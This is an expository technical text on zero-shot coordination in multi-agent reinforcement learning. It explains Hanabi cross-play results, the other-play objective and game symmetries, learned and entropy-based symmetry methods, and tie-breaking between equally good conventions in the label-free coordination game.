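The best-known evidence that co-adapted agents fail with partners they did not train with comes from a 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues. Its experiment shows the failure in detail, though it is now mainly of historical interest because later methods have achieved higher scores.

Hu and colleagues compared the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time, with three variants of it. The first added an auxiliary task, in which the agent also learned to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. The second retrained the agents with shuffled colours, so that a card one player saw as red might appear blue to the other. The third combined both changes.

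For each method, they trained 12 models, using four network architectures with three random seeds each. They paired every model with every other model of the same method, and each pair played 10,000 games. The table gives average scores out of 25, with standard errors. The last column leaves out the model that did worst with the others.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
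|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 ± 0.04 | 2.52 ± 0.34 | 3.02 ± 0.39 |
| SAD, shuffled colours | 23.93 ± 0.02 | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 18.28 ± 0.36 |
| SAD, auxiliary task | 24.09 ± 0.03 | 17.65 ± 0.69 | 21.09 ± 0.18 |
| SAD, both changes | 24.06 ± 0.02 | 22.07 ± 0.11 | 22.49 ± 0.18 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so a designer looking only at them would have had almost no reason to prefer one method to another. In cross-play, the best method scored almost nine times as much as the base method. Leaving out the worst SAD model barely raised the average, so one bad run did not cause the failure.

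Both changes were effective, but the auxiliary task alone produced a higher cross-play score than shuffling the colours. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encouraged agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. Network size also mattered. With shuffled colours, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complicated networks developed different strategies and scored lower when paired.

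To see what went wrong, Hu and colleagues took the agent with the best cross-play score from each method, along with its worst partner. They recorded 1,000 self-play games for each agent and counted how often each action followed each of the partner's actions. In one SAD pair, the first agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner understood it as "play your second card". Each reading worked within the agent's own training pair, but the rules of Hanabi support neither.

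Shuffling removed conventions of this kind, because an agent cannot rely on a code tied to one colour if its partner sees the colours differently. The retrained agents tended to use colour hints to mark a card worth saving or to clarify a later hint about rank. Hu and colleagues say that experienced human players don't usually play this way, but that it is easy to understand. Some arbitrary conventions survived. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", though "play your fourth card" would have worked just as well. Shuffling leaves this code intact because its meaning is the same for every colour.

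### The trial with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with each of two bots, without being told how the bots had been trained or how they played. One bot was the best agent trained with both changes, and the other was a published self-play agent, chosen as the best of its group in cross-play. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, and the order of the bots alternated between participants.

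People averaged 15.75 points (standard error 1.23) with the retrained bot and 9.15 (standard error 1.18) with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the retrained bot and 85 per cent with the self-play bot, but kept the points they had already scored. The retrained bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three, which would be unlikely if the bots were equally good ($p = 0.004$). An earlier study had reported an average of about 15 for a bot hand-coded to play well with people.

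The trial is weaker evidence about arbitrary conventions than it appears from the scores. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, and was not among the agents that averaged 2.52 in cross-play. It could therefore already cooperate with some separately trained partners, but it still did badly with people. The bots also differed in more than the shuffled colours, since Hu and colleagues had trained one themselves and downloaded the other. The result shows that one complete training method produced a better partner for these players than another, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

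Later tests paired agents with the bot trained to imitate online human games, and counted a game as 0 if the team lost all its lives. The 12 SAD agents from 2020 averaged 0.83 points with this bot, according to *Off-Belief Learning*. New agents that Cui and colleagues trained with shuffled colours averaged 21.77 in cross-play but only 8.55 with the bot. Agents from another of their methods averaged less in cross-play (17.17) but more with the bot (13.03). *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) calls cross-play an easily computed proxy for coordination with completely different agents or with people, and these results support that description.

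Scores with people may not measure everything that matters either. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning, although both kinds scored similarly.

### What the prohibition costs

Conventions are useful, so an agent that gives them up may score lower. *Off-Belief Learning* offers a way to measure this loss in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained agents that relied only on grounded information, and these averaged 20.92 points in self-play. They then trained three further levels of agents, each of which interpreted a partner's actions as if they came from the level below. The top level averaged 24.10, so interpreting a partner's actions in this way added about three points.

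Most of this gain does not require arbitrary co-adaptation. When top-level agents from separate runs played together, they averaged 23.76, only about a third of a point below their self-play score. Another run of the same method could largely reproduce their conventions, so the prohibition on arbitrary co-adaptation does not rule them out.

Standard self-play can sometimes avoid incompatible conventions. Forkel and colleagues increased the entropy bonus, which rewards agents for choosing more randomly during training, and had the agents always take their most probable action after training. In two-player Hanabi, this raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. The same approach failed in Yokai, where the gap between the two scores closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

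The loss in return is much larger in some games. The swerving robots get 2 if they have agreed on a side and only 1 if they slow down, so refusing an arbitrary agreement halves the best possible return. A firm that builds both robots has no reason to accept this loss. A firm that builds only one, and has no agreement with the other maker, can get 1 by slowing down but would average 0 by picking a side.

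## Ignoring labels: symmetries and other-play

To avoid arbitrary conventions, a designer has to recognise them during training, before the partner is available. Hu and colleagues proposed the first formal criterion for recognising them. The designers know the same game but share no names for its parts, so a policy must not depend on those names. If swapping two names leaves the game unchanged, a policy should not favour one over the other.

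### Symmetries of a game

A relabelling $\phi$ gives every state, action and observation a new name from the same list, with no name used twice. It is a symmetry of the game if, for all states, actions and observations,

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$
$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = O(o \mid s, a),$$
$$R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s, a).$$

The renamed game then has the same transitions, observations and rewards as the original. Treutlein and colleagues also require the starting states to keep their probabilities, $b_0(\phi(s)) = b_0(s)$. The set of all symmetries, $\Phi$, always includes the identity, which changes nothing.

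Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves up, down, left or right through a room with a goal in the centre. Mirroring the room from left to right is a symmetry if the actions "left" and "right" are also swapped. Swapping the actions alone would make a robot on the left of the goal move away from it instead of towards it, so that is not a symmetry. Mirroring the room from top to bottom and swapping "up" and "down" is also a symmetry, as is combining the two mirrorings.

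A symmetry also acts on policies. To relabel a history, one relabels each action and observation in it, and the relabelled policy $\phi(\pi_i)$ satisfies

$$\phi(\pi_i)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi_i(a \mid \tau).$$

In the mirrored room, the relabelled robot makes the mirrored move and reaches the goal just as fast. Nothing in the game distinguishes its policy from the original, so self-play may end with either one.

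### The other-play objective

Self-play scores an agent with the exact partner it trained with. Other-play scores it with a randomly relabelled version of that partner:

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \mathcal{U}(\Phi)}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\mathcal{U}(\Phi)$ is the uniform distribution over the symmetries. The learning rule returns a joint policy that maximises this value.

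For the two swerving robots, the only symmetry besides the identity exchanges right and left for both robots. If both always swerve right, relabelling makes the partner swerve left half the time, so the value is $\frac{1}{2}(2) + \frac{1}{2}(-2) = 0$. Relabelling doesn't affect slowing down, whose value stays 1. Forkel and colleagues use this game to show that other-play selects the action that a stranger can also select.

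The objective relabels only one of the two agents, although neither designer knows the other's labels. Hu and colleagues prove that this makes no difference. Let $\pi_i^\Phi$ be the policy that draws a symmetry at random when the episode starts and follows $\phi(\pi_i)$ until it ends. Then

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = J(\pi_1^\Phi, \pi_2^\Phi).$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Relabelling both agents by the same symmetry leaves their return unchanged, because the whole episode unfolds as before under new names. So for any $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ in $\Phi$, $J(\pi_1, \phi_2(\pi_2)) = J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi_2)))$.
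2. Since this holds for every $\phi_1$, it also holds on average over a random one: $J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi_2)))\right]$.
3. Applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, and every symmetry can be undone. For a fixed $\phi_1$, the combination of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ therefore runs through every member of $\Phi$ exactly once as $\phi_2$ does. If $\phi_2$ is uniformly random, so is the combination, whatever $\phi_1$ happens to be. A fresh and independent draw $\phi'$ can replace it.
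4. This leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi'}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi'(\pi_2))\right]$, in which each agent follows its own randomly relabelled policy. That is the return of $\pi_1^\Phi$ with $\pi_2^\Phi$.

We can check this result with the swerving robots. If each robot independently picks a side at random, the four equally likely outcomes give rewards of 2, −2, −2 and 2, which again average 0.

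During training, a designer working alone can therefore calculate how a policy would score if the other designer found the same policy with different labels.

### The claim that other-play is optimal

Hu and colleagues define a meta-equilibrium as a choice of learning rule for each designer such that neither can raise the expected return by switching to another rule. They claim that the best meta-equilibrium is for both designers to use other-play.

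The argument follows from the proof above. Suppose one designer's rule produces $\pi_1$ for the first seat and the other's produces $\rho_2$ for the second. Without shared labels, each rule is as likely to produce any relabelled version of its policy as the original. The pair's expected return is then $J(\pi_1^\Phi, \rho_2^\Phi)$, which equals $J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi_1, \rho_2)$, so no combination of rules can achieve an expected return above the maximum of $J_{\mathrm{OP}}$. If both designers use other-play and find the same best joint policy, they achieve this maximum, and neither can improve on it by switching rules.

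Agents may not "find the same best joint policy", because two joint policies may both reach the highest value without being relabelled versions of each other. Pairing half of one with half of the other may then score much less. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the 2020 proof implicitly assumes this never happens.

### From ten levers to Hanabi

In the lever game, any reordering of the nine levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, and the 0.9 lever always stays where it is. That makes $9! = 362{,}880$ symmetries, but there is no need to go through them one by one. Let the two agents pull the 0.9 lever with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. A random reordering spreads the rest of the partner's probability evenly over the other nine levers, so the other-play value has the same form as the earlier return from hedging, but with a separate probability for each agent:

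$$J_{\mathrm{OP}} = 0.9\,q_1 q_2 + \frac{(1 - q_1)(1 - q_2)}{9}.$$

This is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so the highest value occurs where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are each 0 or 1. The values at those four points are 0.9, 0, 0 and $\frac{1}{9}$. Under other-play, both agents therefore choose the 0.9 lever, however they would have divided their pulls among the other nine.

Such a calculation is infeasible for larger games, but Hu and colleagues show that one can slightly modify an ordinary self-play program to optimise the same objective.

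1. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a separate random symmetry for each agent.
2. It translates everything an agent observes into that agent's private labels.
3. It translates the action that the agent chooses back into the labels of the game.
4. It updates the policies as usual, and draws new symmetries for the next episode.

The draws must be separate because, if both agents received the same relabelling, their labels would still match, and by the first step of the proof they could keep any convention.

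In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the $5! = 120$ permutations of the five colours as symmetries. The ranks are not interchangeable, because players must stack the cards in order. The 2020 experiment shuffled the colours in this way, which removed codes tied to a single colour. A player can still learn from how many cards a colour hint points at, where they are in the hand, and the fact that they share a colour.

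Before settling on other-play, Hu and colleagues tried several approaches, including large training populations and agents that reason about a partner's reasoning to a fixed depth. None produced high cross-play scores in Hanabi. They write that this is unsurprising in hindsight, since all these approaches would also fail in the lever game.

### What other-play needs and what it misses

Other-play needs a list of symmetries before training starts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that finding the list could be a separate optimisation problem. A person can write the list for Hanabi by reading the rules, but perhaps nobody knows the symmetries of traffic or of a simulator with thousands of variables.

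A computer cannot easily find a game's symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding them in a Dec-POMDP is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. No known algorithm solves every case of that problem in polynomial time. The networks here would also have to contain every state of the game, and Hanabi has far too many to write down.

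The 2020 definition also excludes some symmetries because it doesn't allow the players to swap places. Suppose two movers carry a table, and each can lead or follow. They earn 1 if one leads and the other follows, 0.5 if both lead, and nothing if both follow. The plan "the first mover leads" guarantees a return of 1 only if the designers agree on who is first. Without that agreement, each agent is equally likely to have learned either role, and the expected return is $\frac{1}{4}(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.625$. If each mover instead leads with probability $\frac{2}{3}$, the expected return rises to $\frac{2}{3}$.

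Treutlein and colleagues extend the objective to cover such exchanges, as well as games in which the agents have different actions. They show that the best policies under this objective may have to randomise, as in the table example. This is a problem for the relabelling program because it relies on methods for ordinary Dec-POMDPs, which always have an optimal policy that does not randomise. Treutlein and colleagues therefore train on the extended objective directly, using a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities to raise the return.

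The most serious limit of other-play is that separate runs can learn different conventions when no symmetry connects them. For example, one run might use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", while another uses it to mean "play your fourth card". Other-play never pairs an agent that uses one of these codes with an agent that uses the other, and both codes can earn a high other-play score. In the 2020 experiment, basic other-play agents scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the objective itself may cause this gap, in which case better optimisation would not close it.

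### Learning symmetries from returns

Muglich and colleagues address both the missing list and the missing connections by loosening the definition of a symmetry. Their expected return symmetries are relabellings of actions and observations that turn the best joint policies into other best joint policies, even if the relabelling changes the game's transitions and rewards.

In one example, two players each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 0, they receive a point immediately. If both choose 1, they receive the point one step later, and if they differ, they get nothing. Exchanging 0 and 1 turns one optimal convention into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry. It is not a symmetry of the game itself, because it changes when the point arrives.

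The formal definition considers only policies that try every action at least occasionally, with probabilities

$$\pi_i(a \mid \tau_i) = \frac{\exp(Q_i(\tau_i, a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q_i(\tau_i, b)/\alpha)}.$$

Here $Q_i(\tau_i, a)$ is the expected return after agent $i$ takes action $a$ at history $\tau_i$ and everyone then follows the joint policy. A larger $\alpha$ makes the choice of action more random. A relabelling qualifies if it maps every best policy of this form to another best policy of this form. Without the randomness, agents would visit only a few histories, and a relabelling could scramble their behaviour at all the others without lowering the return.

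Every ordinary symmetry meets this definition, so the new set is at least as large as the old one. If the set contains only the identity, other-play is the same as self-play. A larger set prepares an agent for more kinds of partner, but a set containing every conceivable rearrangement of policies would train the agent for a partner that behaves at random.

Each designer can find the relabellings without knowing the symmetries in advance. The designer trains several self-play policies and freezes them. A program then picks two actions to exchange and trains a small network to rewrite the observations so that the frozen policies still score well after the exchange. The designer keeps the relabellings that best preserve the return and runs other-play with them.

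In a two-player Hanabi experiment, each simulated designer trained six self-play policies, tried 64 random exchanges of actions and kept the best 11 relabellings. The designer then trained five policies with other-play and entered the one with the highest return. Each method had five designers. In cross-play, agents from ordinary self-play averaged 4.02 points, those trained with all 120 colour permutations averaged 8.61, and those trained with the 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64. All three methods scored between 23.7 and 24.1 in self-play.

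This large improvement is consistent with the explanation that the learned relabellings connect conventions that colour permutations do not connect. However, the two baselines are weak. Hu and colleagues had reached 15.32 with colour permutations alone, but they used a different learning method, which may account for part of the difference.

The results in Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game, are less convincing. On the one layout tested, the new method raised the average cross-play return from 6.74 to 15.8. But self-play agents scored 162 with their own partners, while agents trained with the learned relabellings scored only 28 with theirs. The gap between self-play and cross-play narrowed mainly because agents did much worse with their own partners.

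The looser definition can also discard useful information. In the game with the delayed point, once 0 and 1 count as interchangeable, every joint policy has an other-play value of $\frac{1}{2}$. Yet two designers who both preferred the earlier payment would earn 1. Muglich and colleagues did not test cross-play in this game. They checked only that their program could recover the exchange of 0 and 1, and they perturbed it slightly away from the identity so that it would.

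They also note that the results depend heavily on which self-play policies the designer starts with. They add that relabelling actions and observations still cannot connect every pair of incompatible conventions, so the method fails in a repeated game with only two levers.

### Symmetric policies from high entropy

Forkel and colleagues obtain symmetric policies without supplying or learning a list of symmetries. Their theorem explains why it can work to train agents with a strong entropy bonus and then have them take the most probable action, as in the method described earlier.

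The result covers policies stored as a table, with one adjustable number for each history and action. Once the bonus exceeds some finite size, there is exactly one joint policy at which the training updates stop. Exact updates in infinitely small steps reach that policy from any starting point, so initialisation no longer affects which policy training produces.

The resting point must also stay the same under every symmetry of the game. Relabelling a joint policy by a symmetry changes neither its return nor its entropy, so the relabelled resting point is also a resting point, and it must be the same one because there is only one.

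The convergence guarantee doesn't cover ordinary step sizes, estimated gradients or neural networks, which are all used in practice. An earlier version of the paper claimed convergence for the first two, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in the proof. They still believe the claim is true.

The theorem also requires that the bonus reward randomness only at the current step, as the usual bonus does. If agents are also rewarded for reaching situations where they will act randomly later, a bigger bonus can make things worse. Forkel and colleagues give an example that adds a second round to the swerving game. This round has ten meaningless actions, and the robots reach it only by swerving to matching sides. The extra randomness available there gives them a further reason to settle on a side.

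At the resting point, the probabilities have the exponential form given above, so the most probable action is the one with the highest expected return, given how the partner behaves during training. This works well in the original swerving game, where all the robots learn to slow down once the bonus coefficient exceeds a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

But the partner behaves very randomly during training, which can make a good action look bad. Forkel and colleagues demonstrate this with a signalling game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can send one of two signals without losing points, give up points to show Bob the animal, or quit and collect 1 point. If she does not quit, Bob can either guess the animal, which gains the team 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quit for 1 point. The two signals are interchangeable, so the best symmetric plan is for Alice to show Bob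 the animal and for Bob to name it. When showing takes away 3 points, this plan earns 7, and training with a strong bonus finds it. When showing takes away 8, the plan still earns 2, but Alice learns to quit for 1 because Bob's guesses during training are too random for showing him the animal to earn more than quitting.

The same weakness appears in the ten-lever game. With a nearly random partner, each lever with a payoff of 1 has an expected return of about 0.1, and the 0.9 lever has about 0.09. Training above the threshold therefore leaves the nine levers tied for most probable, and agents that choose among them at random earn $\frac{1}{9}$ on average. A strong entropy bonus stops agents from preferring one of the nine, but doesn't lead them to the 0.9 lever. Forkel and colleagues report a smaller game of this kind, with payoffs of 3, 3 and 2 for matching actions. Their method earns 1.5,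 although always choosing the last action would earn 2.

### Current cross-play scores in Hanabi

The high-entropy method works much better in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues appear to have published the best cross-play scores for trained agents. The table gives the results from their better network, which processes public and private information separately. The earlier records are the ones they cite for comparison.

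| Players | Self-play | Cross-play | Earlier record in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.49 ± 0.02 | 24.46 ± 0.02 | 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.66 ± 0.02 | 24.55 ± 0.03 | 23.02 |
| 4 | 24.55 ± 0.01 | 24.30 ± 0.03 | none cited |
| 5 | 23.73 ± 0.02 | 23.59 ± 0.03 | none cited |

No team can score 25 with every deck, so the two- and three-player agents have little left to gain. Versions of off-belief learning set both earlier records. Forkel and colleagues also ran off-belief learning with a newer implementation, and it scored 24.30 with two players and 24.47 with three. The high-entropy method beats that three-player score by only 0.08 points. But it trains much faster, taking a little over 40 hours on one graphics processor for a two-player run, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning.

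The scores depend on carefully chosen settings. One controls how much the learner relies on its own estimates of future reward rather than the rewards it receives. In a separate set of runs, two-player agents averaged 24.48 in cross-play at the chosen value of 0.9, 16.18 at 0.8, and 14.96 at 1.0. Forkel and colleagues explain that inaccurate estimates can favour one of several equivalent actions and so bring arbitrary choices back in. Designers who agreed only to "use a strong entropy bonus" might not get the scores in the table.

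Each average also comes from only four training runs, or five for the five-player game. With the weak bonus, two sets of four runs under the same stated settings averaged 15.45 and 22.78, so a weak-bonus average from four runs is unreliable. The strong bonus was much more stable, averaging 24.45 and 24.48 in the corresponding sets.

The standard errors are probably too small. Four two-player agents can form 12 ordered pairings, but the pairings are not independent because they reuse the same four runs. Forkel and colleagues propose using each run in only one pairing, though they kept the usual calculation for the Hanabi table because training takes a lot of compute. Wolski and colleagues used the stricter method to test other-play in Yokai, with eight runs for each implementation. For partners from the same implementation, the average was 4.89, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.61 to 5.17.

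None of these cross-play scores directly tests whether the Hanabi agents ignore labels. Forkel and colleagues pair the agents as trained, so if every run preferred the same colour, the score would not drop. When Treutlein and colleagues evaluate other-play, they randomly relabel each policy before pairing. Doing the same with the colours in Hanabi would reveal such a shared preference.

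## Ties between equally good policies

The argument that other-play is optimal assumes that both designers find the same best joint policy, apart from its labels. Treutlein and colleagues present a two-round game with two levers in which this assumption fails. For their analysis, they had to define exactly what it means for designers to share no labels, because Hu and colleagues had relied on an intuitive definition.

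### The label-free coordination game

Two games differ only in their labels if renaming the players, states, actions and observations of one turns it into the other, with the same transition probabilities, observation probabilities, rewards and starting states. A symmetry of a game is a renaming that leaves the game unchanged.

The renaming may differ between players. Suppose two players each pull one of two numbered levers, and they earn 1 if the numbers match and lose 1 otherwise. If only the second player's levers swap numbers, the players now earn 1 for pulling levers with different numbers. The payoff table is reversed, but the problem is the same, because any joint policy for one version translates into a joint policy for the other with the same expected return.

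Treutlein and colleagues use this idea to define the label-free coordination game, a game among the designers. For an original game $G$ with two agents, the label-free game has four steps.

1. Each designer receives a separate copy of $G$ with randomly chosen labels, which are always plain numbers.
2. Each designer runs a learning rule on that copy and gets a joint policy.
3. An evaluator translates both joint policies back into the labels of $G$. If several translations are possible, the evaluator picks one at random.
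4. The evaluator pairs the first designer's policy for the first seat with the second designer's policy for the second seat. Both designers receive the pair's expected return.

If the designers use the learning rules $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, each receives

$$U_G(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \mathbb{E}_{G_1, G_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{f_1, f_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma_1(G_1),\, \rho \sim \sigma_2(G_2)}\left[J_G\big(f_1(\pi)_1, f_2(\rho)_2\big)\right],$$

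where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the random copies and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the random translations back to $G$. The label-free coordination problem is to find the single rule $\sigma$ that does best when every designer uses it. That rule maximises $U_G(\sigma, \sigma)$, averaged over the games that might come up.

Because the translation is random, agents in the label-free coordination game always meet a randomly relabelled partner, as they do in other-play. Any two translations of the same copy differ by a symmetry of $G$, so choosing one at random has the same effect as using a fixed translation and then relabelling the result with a random symmetry. But the partner in other-play comes from the agent's own training run, while the partner in the label-free game comes from another designer's run.

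### Two levers, two rounds

The problem appears in a two-round game where two players each pull one of two levers per round. They earn 1 in a round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

The game has four symmetries: changing nothing, exchanging the players, exchanging the levers for both players, and making both exchanges. Exchanging the levers for only one player turns every match into a mismatch, so it produces a different copy of the game and is not a symmetry.

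Other-play scores a joint policy as if each player followed a randomly relabelled version of it. The best score can therefore be found among policies that treat the two levers alike and the two players alike. Such a policy pulls each lever with probability $\frac{1}{2}$ in the first round, so the players match half the time and their expected reward is 0.

Suppose they mismatched. They could both move to the first player's lever, but only if the designers agreed on which player is first, and the random labels hide this. So let each player repeat their own lever with probability $p$ and otherwise switch to the partner's. They match if exactly one of them switches, which gives an expected reward in the second round of

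$$2p(1-p) - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = -(1-2p)^2.$$

The best they can do is choose at random, with $p = \frac{1}{2}$, for an expected reward of 0. Treutlein and colleagues mistakenly write that the reward is 0 for every $p$, but their proof still holds because it only requires the reward to be at most 0.

Now suppose the players matched in the first round, and let each repeat with probability $r$. They match again if both repeat or both switch, so the expected reward is

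$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 - 2r(1-r) = (2r-1)^2.$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 both at $r = 1$ and at $r = 0$. Two joint policies are therefore equally good. In one, players repeat their lever after a match, and in the other they switch to the lever that neither of them pulled. Each has an expected return of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If a player who repeats meets a player who switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second. Their expected return is

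$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

They would do better to ignore what they saw and pull levers at random in both rounds, for an expected return of 0.

If a learning rule returns the repeating policy with probability $q$ and the switching policy otherwise, agents from two separate runs can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2q(1-q)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2q-1)^2.$$

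If both agents are equally likely to repeat or switch after a match, their expected return is 0, so they gain nothing from seeing each other's first move. Neither designer can fix this alone, because every policy has an expected return of 0 against such a partner.

If the split is uneven, a designer can gain by abandoning the shared rule. If the rule returns the repeating policy 60 per cent of the time, two designers who both use it expect 0.02, but a designer who always repeats expects 0.1 with a partner who still uses the rule. The designers are therefore not in equilibrium, even though every policy the rule returns maximises the other-play objective.

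### Why other-play cannot choose

A relabelling applies to the whole episode, so if the two levers exchange names, a player who pulled lever 1 twice now pulls lever 2 twice, which is still repeating. Exchanging the players also changes nothing, because both follow the same policy. All four symmetries leave both the repeating policy and the switching policy unchanged.

In the ten-lever game, by contrast, "pull lever 3" and "pull lever 8" are relabelled versions of each other, so other-play pairs them during training and reveals the conflict. But it never pairs a repeating agent with a switching one, so each agent trains only with partners that follow its own convention, and both conventions score $\frac{1}{2}$.

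Benintendi and colleagues observe that existing zero-shot methods mostly work by discouraging arbitrary symmetry breaking during training. That is not enough when equally good policies tie, because agents can respect every symmetry of the game and still learn conflicting conventions.

A strong entropy bonus doesn't help either. According to a theorem by Forkel and colleagues, training with a large enough bonus can settle on only one policy. In this game, that policy is to pull levers at random in both rounds, because every lever then has the same expected return. The agents avoid the conflict, but they also lose the $\frac{1}{2}$ that either convention would have earned.

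The tie depends on there being exactly two levers. With ten levers and the same rewards, players who matched can both repeat, but if they switch, they have nine other levers to choose from and no way to agree on one. Repeating is therefore the only best policy, and Treutlein and colleagues consider it a good solution. Its expected return is $-0.7$. The players expect $-0.8$ in the first round, where they match one time in ten, and $0.1$ in the second. In the second round, if they matched before, they are certain to match again, and if they didn't, they choose at random between the two levers they just pulled.

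Another approach is to count more relabellings as symmetries, so that repeating and switching become versions of each other. The general procedure for choosing among equilibria that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988 has this effect. Treutlein and colleagues translate the ten-lever version into the procedure's format. In that format, a symmetry can swap levers in the second round but not in the first, because second-round rewards don't depend on earlier actions.

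This is too strict, because a policy that respects all these symmetries must pull levers at random in both rounds, which lowers the expected return from $-0.7$ to $-1.6$. Players restricted in this way also could never form a code during the episode by learning what each other's messages mean. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether some intermediate notion of symmetry would remove the ties and still let players coordinate as well as possible.

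### What the two theorems say

The two-lever game shows that a learning rule can maximise the other-play objective in every run and still fall short of the best possible score in the label-free coordination problem. This happens even if the rule only sometimes learns to repeat on one copy of the game and only sometimes learns to switch on another.

Sharing a random seed would not solve the problem. In the label-free coordination game, the designers' copies have different labels, which changes the training data. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to have much the same effect as changing the seed.

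The designers need a way to rank tied policies that gives the same result on every copy. Treutlein and colleagues define a tie-breaking function that takes a game and a joint policy and returns a number between 0 and 1. The function has to meet three conditions.

- Among the policies with the highest other-play value, at least one has the highest number.
- Two policies get the same number only if random relabelling makes them identical.
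- A policy and its translation into another copy of the game get the same number.

Other-play with tie-breaking is the learning rule that finds the policies with the highest other-play value and returns the one to which a tie-breaking function assigns the highest number. The function could favour policies whose actions are more strongly correlated, which in the two-lever game means repeating, or policies that training finds more often.

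By the second theorem, this rule is optimal in the label-free coordination problem, and designers who all use it are in equilibrium. The best possible score equals the highest other-play value, which is $\frac{1}{2}$ in the two-lever game.

The proof first shows that the rule reaches this score. The numbers are the same on every copy, so all the designers keep translations of one policy, and their agents achieve its other-play value. The proof then shows that no other shared rule can do better. Under any shared rule, the random labels make the agents behave, on average, like a joint policy that treats interchangeable actions and players alike. Such a policy's return equals its other-play value, so the return cannot exceed the maximum.

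To show that an optimal shared rule is an equilibrium, Treutlein and colleagues adapt a proof that Emmons and others published in 2021. Suppose one of $n$ interchangeable designers could gain $d$ by switching alone to a different rule. Now let each designer independently switch to that rule with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that exactly one switches is about $n\varepsilon$, so the expected gain is about $n\varepsilon d$. The chance that two or more switch is of order $\varepsilon^2$, so any resulting loss is smaller than the gain when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The designers would all be using the same randomised rule and scoring more than before, which contradicts the optimality of the original rule.

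### Breaking ties with a hash

The second theorem applies to any function that meets the three conditions. For their experiments, Treutlein and colleagues used a small, untrained neural network with random weights. They called its outputs hash values, after the functions programmers use to assign short codes to data. Every designer generates the same network from an agreed seed.

Each designer then proceeds as follows.

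1. The designer trains $K$ joint policies with other-play.
2. For each one, the designer simulates a sample of episodes, in which each player follows a randomly relabelled version of the policy.
3. The designer rewrites every episode without labels. The first lever a player pulls becomes 0, and if the player later pulls a different one, it becomes 1.
4. The network assigns a number to each rewritten episode, and the designer averages these numbers over the sample and over both orderings of the players.
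5. The designer keeps the joint policy with the highest average.

Rewriting makes the result independent of the labels. Pulling lever 1 twice produces the record 0, 0, and so does pulling lever 2 twice. Pulling lever 1 and then lever 2 produces 0, 1, and so does pulling them in the opposite order.

In the two-lever game, the choice depends on only two records. The two policies behave differently only after a match in the first round, which happens half the time. The repeating policy then always produces the same record, $h_R$, and the switching policy always produces another, $h_S$. If $w(h)$ is the network's number for record $h$, the averages for the two policies differ by

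$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[w(h_R) - w(h_S)\right].$$

The designers keep the policy whose record has the larger number. Because the weights are random, this choice doesn't depend on the merits of either policy.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that this function meets the three conditions with probability 1 if it is modified so that the random number also depends on the relabelled game. For the proof, they assume that only finitely many distinct policies are tied and that different policies lead to different distributions of episodes. They used the simpler version above in their experiments, and leave open how far it works in general.

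### The experiment

Treutlein and colleagues used other-play to train 320 joint policies on the two-lever game, each with its own random seed and three million steps of play. Training produced one of the two tied policies 163 times and the other 157 times, so choosing the more common policy would not have reliably broken the tie.

The researchers divided the policies into 10 sets of 32, each representing one designer. Each designer applied the hash to $K$ policies and kept the one with the highest value. In each test, all designers used the same hash seed, and the researchers repeated the test with 20 seeds. They evaluated every pair of designers on the original game with randomly relabelled agents, instead of training on separate relabelled copies. They consider this realistic because their training method should not depend on how the levers are numbered.

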